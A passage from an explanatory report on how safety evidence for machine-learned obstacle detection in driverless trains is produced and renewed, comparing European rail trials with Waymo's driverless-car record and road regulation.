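| Miss rates, robustness, explanations | Needed again in full, because any parameter may have changed |
| Limits of a monitor that uses the network's internal features | Needed again, because training changes those features |

The track test is the most expensive evidence to renew, but if the train recorded the raw sensor data, the developers can run the new network on the recordings instead of staging every approach again. At 20 seconds each, the 17,940 approaches in the earlier example amount to about 100 hours of recordings. Ten computers processing them in real time would finish in about ten hours, compared with nearly 3,000 hours on the track. This works only if the train did not brake before reaching the distance at which detection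 is required, because a different network might have let it continue.

However, recordings become less useful as test evidence the more they are reused. Developers who study the failures and retrain will gradually fit the network to those particular nights and dummies, even if they never train on the recordings directly. A developer therefore needs a reserve of recordings that only the assessor uses, and has to add new ones regularly.

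The developers should also compare the two versions approach by approach. Suppose the old network missed 80 of 10,000 people and the new one misses 50, but the old one detected 20 of those 50. The new network misses fewer people overall, but the 20 may have something in common, such as dark raincoats. If the developers cannot correct this weakness without causing other errors, it belongs in section 2½.

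### An automated pipeline for the evidence

Safe.trAIn designed a process called safe MLOps to renew such evidence quickly. The name comes from a way of working in which a software team releases frequent updates and uses experience from operation to improve the next one. A new network passes through these stages:

1. Programs check the quality of the data, train the network and test it on its own.
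2. The complete software runs in a simulated railway, and then on the real computer with real sensors.
3. On the track, the network first runs in shadow mode, in which it processes live images but cannot brake. Only then does it control the train in tests.
4. Independent assessors examine the updated safety case, and the train enters service.
5. The train records unfamiliar situations, which become data for the next version.

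Each stage adds its results to the safety case. A central store is meant to hold the parameters, data and test results, so that an assessor can trace a claim to the exact version it concerns. Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describe SafAIre, a cloud platform from the project, which evaluates models by a standard procedure.

Some of the evidence still requires human work. Zeller and Schnitzer report that experts have to interpret the three-dimensional charts from one of the data-quality tools, and that no pipeline can generate the reviews that support the process-based evidence. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues had also left open how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the ODD changes, and how assessors could reuse results from an earlier version.

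The road-vehicle project ADSO worked on the same problem for software updates. Its *Schlussbericht* reports four industrial trials in which the project's tools shortened the time to a safe release and made safety-related changes easier to trace. This approach suits conventional software better than a trained network, because developers of conventional software can more easily confine an update to one part of the system.

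Conventional railway software receives updates months or years apart, because each new assessment takes so long. A pipeline could reduce the testing to days, but assessors would still need time to read and judge, and Röhrig and Walter expect trained networks to need more of that judgement. An operator is therefore likely to submit several improvements together.

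## What have trial trains and driverless cars shown in operation?

Several trains with machine-learned perception have run on real track since 2025, and one of them carried passengers. Each had a supervisor on board who could stop it. Permission for such a run covers the train and supervisor together, so it does not show that an authority would accept the perception system in place of a driver. Driverless cars have entered public service in a different way.

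| | AutomatedTrain, Germany | Stabling trial, Netherlands | EDITA, Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Test centre and a railway company's site | Main line with other traffic, and yards | Branch line in open country |
| Highest speed | 40 km/h | 80 or 125 km/h, but 20 km/h in obstacle tests | 60 km/h |
| On board | Safety driver | Safety driver and test staff | Supervising driver, crew and passengers |
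| Published distance | None | 392 km | Over 3,000 km |
| Published misses | No figure | None reported | No figure |
| Published false stops | No figure | Causes described, but no count | None, according to the company |

### Two German trains with different software

The AutomatedTrain project ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million of public money. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes how Siemens converted a Mireo regional train so that it could prepare itself for service, check its own equipment, and drive from a siding to a platform and back. When the perception system finds an object, a processing module decides whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. A digital map helps the system recognise fixed parts of the railway.

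The Mireo made these journeys in a protected environment at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, running at up to 40 km/h on track with ETCS. Only a safety driver was on board. The partners presented the project in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026).

A second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, ran on the open network with a Bosch obstacle detector in shadow mode, so the detector was never relied on to stop the train. The two trains had nearly identical hardware but different software, so the Stuttgart runs provide no direct evidence about the detector that controlled the Mireo.

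The AutomatedTrain test conditions support the claim that a train can make a short automated trip at low speed on protected track. This is narrower than the conclusion of Marc Ludwig, Siemens Mobility's head of rail infrastructure, in the company's announcement, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible". Neither the announcement nor the project's handbook gives figures for kilometres driven, missed obstacles or false stops.

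TÜV Süd assessed the project's requirements and system architecture, which the partners developed under phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126. Those phases end before detailed design, validation and acceptance. Siemens describes the project as groundwork for subsequent approval. Its safety platform, AVVO, brings the train to a safe state after a malfunction, but a network that overlooks a person may be working as built, in which case there is no malfunction for AVVO to detect.

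Next, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn plan to control an ICE 4 high-speed train remotely on depot tracks and to develop AI-based obstacle detection there (Siemens Mobility, 2025).

### Forty-nine runs between Hengelo and Enschede

The Dutch operator NS and the manufacturer CAF published far more about their trial. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, describe 49 automated runs with a converted passenger train between June and September 2025. The runs totalled about 392 km and 9 hours 45 minutes, on a busy 8 km main line and in the yards at either end. All took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather and without passengers. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, notes that the same partners had already run a train from a yard to Groningen station in 2023.

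A safety driver and a test supervisor were on board, and either could stop the run. A remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, could also stop the train and then drive it. If the perception unit failed, the train braked and could not move until the unit recovered. The test permits did not allow the team to change the train's ETCS computer, so the automation worked through adapters. ATB, the older Dutch train protection system, remained in use because no Dutch shunting yard has ETCS.

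One trained network looked for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles in images from a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. Another estimated the course of the track as far as the first switch. A separate program with fixed rules then stopped the train for anything on the track or within 0.5 m of it, and slowed the train for anything within 1.5 m. The team left LiDAR out of the moving tests, partly because the unit had reliability problems.

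The team chose the four classes based on what it had seen in its recordings. None of the classes covers a fallen tree or a sofa. The 8,835 training images and 600 validation images also came from the trial's test days, so they provide little evidence about other lines.

To test detection of a person on the track, the team ran a train at 20 km/h towards a mannequin in an adult's reflective vest at least ten times, in a yard by day. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacle during the trial, but ten detections in ten runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses 26% of people. In the validation images, the network missed some distant obstacles and some in crowds.

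Early in the trial, the safety driver had to intervene near obstacles. Braakman and colleagues attribute this to problems integrating the collision avoidance system with the rest of the train, and no interventions were necessary once they had solved them. A lost brake command is as dangerous to a person on the track as a camera that fails to detect them. An observer recorded the number of interventions on each run, but the published results give no total.

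False alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on platforms and from trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. As a result, the train often slowed down at stations. This is tolerable for an empty train, but on a busy line every unnecessary slowdown delays the trains behind.

### Too fast for its own cameras

The trial's own braking calculation assumes a detection range of 50 m for a person, a one-second delay and a deceleration of 1.1 m/s². On these assumptions, the train can stop in time from speeds of up to 34 km/h.

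At that speed, the train needs the whole 50 m to stop. The team had programmed it to stop 15 m before an obstacle, and keeping this margin would reduce the speed to about 28 km/h. At 80 km/h, the train needs 247 m to stop. If it detected a person 50 m ahead, it would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them.

Braakman and colleagues give the highest speed as 125 km/h in some parts of their paper and 80 km/h in another. Both are far above the speed at which the camera could provide protection. On the main line, the trial relied on the safety driver, train protection, level-crossing barriers and people staying off the track. The main-line running showed that the automation could follow a timetable in mixed traffic, which is useful, but it provides very little evidence about obstacle detection.

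Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside the yards and stations. At that speed, 8 km would take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial runs. They do not present the system as ready for deployment, and they left night, severe weather and most equipment failures to later work.

### Passengers on a Czech branch line

The signalling company AŽD has come closest to a passenger service. AŽD (2025) reports that its EDITA train covered more than 3,000 km with passengers between April and early October 2025, at up to 60 km/h. The train ran on a 24 km line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, which AŽD bought after years of disuse.

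*ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík) describes EDITA as a rebuilt diesel railcar without passenger seats. It runs coupled to a coach. When the trips began, the plan was to repeat them monthly until October (Ivolgina and Stolchnev, 2025, *Driverless rail bus trial begins in Czechia*). Czech law still requires a driver to supervise the train, and an AFP report in Digital Journal mentions a conductor and experts checking data on one run.

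AŽD's chief executive, Zdeněk Chrdle, said that the train had no technical malfunctions in its software or control and stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that ignored the signal at a level crossing. These obstacles were unstaged and more varied than a mannequin in a yard.

The number of false stops depends on how an obstacle is defined. AŽD counts the hare as a real obstacle, but the definition from Europe's Rail sets a minimum size of about 50 by 50 cm, so under it the stop would count as unnecessary.

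The distance is also short for such a claim. At no more than 60 km/h, 3,000 km takes at least 50 hours. If the average speed was 20 km/h, the train would have run for 150 hours. Even if it made no false stops in that time, the false-stop rate could be as high as one in 50 hours, while Tagiew's limit is one in 10,000 hours.

AŽD gives no figure for misses. To get one, someone would have to search the recordings for people, vehicles and large animals that the train did not react to. The supervising driver would notice some of them, but a driver and a camera can both miss a deer at the edge of a wood.

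AŽD is also testing cameras at level crossings that signal to the train whether the crossing is clear. This avoids the problem of range, because the camera is next to the crossing however far away the train is. The method suits known danger points, but it cannot cover 24 km of open track. The company wants to start a daily autonomous service on another of its lines by 2030.

### Parts from several suppliers

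EDITA was also the test vehicle for the regional-line demonstration in R2DATO, the project that included the Dutch trial. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme based on more than 20 operating situations. AŽD and Wabtec supplied perception systems for the train.

The main aim was to check whether parts from different companies could replace one another. In an obstacle test, for example, the perception system has to report an object, and the driving module has to stop the train within the limits that ETCS sets. The designers added a layer between ETCS and the automation so that an obstacle can restrict the train's movement without changes to ETCS. The European specification still had gaps in how perception and positioning fit into the overall system, and the partners filled them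 with interim solutions.

Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2025) also includes tests for detecting stray livestock, reading signals, identifying the train's own track and reducing speed in bad weather. In June 2026, about 80 railway experts watched a live run by AŽD, Alstom and Wabtec. AŽD's *Czech Republic at the Centre of European Rail Innovation* calls the demonstration successful but gives no detection distances, misses or false stops. A successful run shows that the parts can exchange the right messages, but a single run would provide little evidence about rare failures.

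### Safety analyses that nobody had joined

R2DATO divided its safety analysis among four teams, covering the automated functions in operation, perception, remote driving, and the modules that process incidents, store data and drive the train. Foreste and Viacava led the work on these modules, and in December 2025 they still could not confirm basic integrity for the driving module.

The designers chose that level because they wanted to use the same module in GoA 2 trains, where a driver can correct it. Without a driver, the module needs other protection. Foreste and Viacava suggest documenting existing safeguards that the analysis may have overlooked, adding independent ones, or having the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs.

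An earlier European project had already identified some of these problems in a previous version of the specification, but the project's safety analysts and designers had hardly spoken to each other. The next version still contained some of the same gaps.

Separating perception from the rest of the system also causes difficulty because protecting a person on the track takes several modules. Perception must detect the person, the processing module must select the response, and the driving module must carry it out. If each fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, the whole chain fails in about 3%, three times the safe.trAIn target for detection. A team analysing one module therefore cannot decide alone what failure rate is acceptable for it.

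Foreste and Viacava state that perception and reaction are hard to separate in a safety analysis. Combining the four analyses was outside their task, and they did not know whether anyone had planned it. They list a joint hazard record as a next step. Six months later, the companies demonstrated a train in which modules of the kind analysed worked together.

The team also looked for a reference system under the Common Safety Method, but found none that could control any of its hazards, not even driverless metros. Existing codes of practice helped with a few hazards, but they were written for trains with a driver in the cab. Tagiew and Balaji's proposal to use the driver as the reference has therefore not yet made these analyses easier to write.

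### What authorities have already authorised

Driverless trains run in regular service outside metros. The mining company Rio Tinto has operated driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, with the approval of the national rail safety regulator. These trains run on the company's own lines through a thinly populated region. Their safety case relies on train protection, remote supervision and protected level crossings, and public descriptions mention no trained neural network that watches the line in place of a driver.

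Another partial precedent comes from trams in several cities, which have systems that warn the driver of a collision or apply the brakes. The driver remains responsible for watching the track, so if the system misses a pedestrian, the tram is no less safe than one without it. An authority can approve such an aid without deciding whether it could replace the driver.

Claij mentions trials of self-driving freight trains in Dutch yards and on the Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam to Germany. Alstom's engineers stated in September 2026 that railways do not yet use AI to detect obstacles where safety depends on it, and none of these cases contradicts that.

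### How driverless cars entered service

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate them on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

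Waymo, a sister company of Google, went through these steps over several years. It started with safety drivers, then removed them in limited areas and opened its service to more riders and cities. It began carrying the public on freeways only in late 2025. The company writes its own safety case, which covers hazards from the vehicle's equipment, its behaviour in traffic and the running of the service. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the case is structured.

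California can also withdraw the permits. In October 2023, it suspended those held by Cruise, a Waymo competitor, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. The state's motor vehicle department also accused Cruise of withholding information about the accident. Granting permission in stages therefore depends on companies reporting their failures honestly, since the authority learns about many failures only from the companies.

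### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for the company to measure injury crashes directly. They were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's analysis, which *Fortune* reported in November 2026. That distance is about 145,000 times what EDITA covered with passengers.

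Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method in a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles. They counted the crashes Waymo must report to the federal road safety agency and divided them by the distance driven. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas. They adjusted the human rate for the kinds of neighbourhood Waymo drives in and for crashes not reported to the police.

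The last adjustment raises the human rate considerably. It assumes that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the recorded number is divided by 0.68. If the 2026 analysis uses the same figure, leaving out the adjustment would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%, so the advantage would remain large even if the adjustment were badly wrong.

Other limits are harder to quantify. Waymo analyses its own record and decides where and in what weather its cars run. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as an attentive person. Waymo also changed its software many times during those miles.

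Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, 270 million driverless miles would be slightly too few to show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

### A closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It continued to carry passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

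Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so the incident does not add to the crash count, even though the cars had failed to recognise a situation that would be obvious to most drivers. Authorities that judged driverless cars only by injuries would have had no reason to act. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no finished repair, *Carscoops* reported.

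A train would have some protection against this mistake. If the signaller has closed a track for engineering work, a train under full ETCS supervision gets no permission to enter it. But train drivers must also react to unusual signals that no computer sends, such as a track worker waving a red flag. A perception system trained to detect people may detect the worker without recognising the warning.

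### What road rules require as evidence

European law requires approval before a fully automated car goes on sale. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer must document its safety concept and show that it manages safety throughout the vehicle's life. The authority checks these documents and arranges tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-relevant events. The EU initially limited such approvals to small series, which also limited the harm an undiscovered fault could do.

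The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations prepared worldwide rules on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. An earlier UN regulation for automated lane keeping used a competent and careful human driver as the standard for which collisions a system must prevent. That standard is stricter than the average driver used for comparison in Waymo's statistics.

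None of these rules requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving before approval. They rely on evidence from several methods, and evidence collection continues after approval. Rail law contains most of the same elements, including independent assessment, conditions of use and monitoring. The main difference from the American approach is that someone other than the manufacturer must accept the evidence before passengers can board.

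### Could trains start in stages?

Railways could begin with empty trains in yards. At 20 km/h, the Dutch train needs 20 m to stop, which is well within its camera's range. The public has no access to a properly closed yard, and railways can train the staff there and have them wear reflective vests. Rail law also allows an authority to limit an authorisation to such conditions and extend it after a new assessment.

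There are good reasons to introduce driverless trains before they can do everything. Johannes Steiniger, a state secretary in the German economics ministry, argues in the Siemens announcement that they could help keep rail services running despite the staff shortage. Introducing them gradually would also reveal practical faults, such as lost brake commands, that cannot be found in recorded images.

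But an accident-free first stage would prove much less for trains than it does for cars, because a car in a city meets pedestrians all the time. Suppose 20 driverless trains each run five hours a day in yards, and each meets a dangerous obstacle once every 10,000 hours of running. Together they would meet fewer than four in a year. A detector that missed a quarter of such obstacles would still have about a one in three chance of getting through the year without a miss.

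Raising a train's speed also changes the task more than moving a car from one city to another does. At 40 km/h, the Dutch train needs 68 m to stop. At 160 km/h, with the same delay and deceleration, it would need about 940 m, and at that distance its stereo camera would show a person less than three pixels high. Success in the yard gives no evidence that the system could detect people at that range. Waymo's freeway problems show that a company with a very good record in cities can still meet new kinds of failure when it extends its service.

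Trains and driverless cars also put different people at risk. A driverless car carries a few passengers who have chosen the service, although the pedestrians around it have not. A train can carry several hundred people, many with no practical alternative. Running it empty protects passengers but not a worker in the yard or a child on a crossing. Railways already have a low accident rate, so their passengers have less to gain from the early introduction of machine-learned perception than road users have from cars that crash less often.

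Trains can partly make up for their small numbers by carrying the detector in shadow mode at full speed on the real line, while a driver remains in charge. If a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours and runs 15 hours a day, it would need about 55 years to meet 299 obstacles. A fleet of 500 would need 40 days. If obstacles are a hundred times rarer, the fleet would need eleven years.

Somebody would still have to find the obstacles that both the driver and the detector missed, and 299 encounters would not cover every kind of weather. But shadow running tests detection at the distances that matter before anyone's life depends on the detector. For a fast line, it therefore makes more sense to remove the driver last than to start with a slow driverless train and gradually raise its speed. The operator would have to pay for both the driver and the sensors until the driver was removed, and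 the German project equipped only one train for shadow running.
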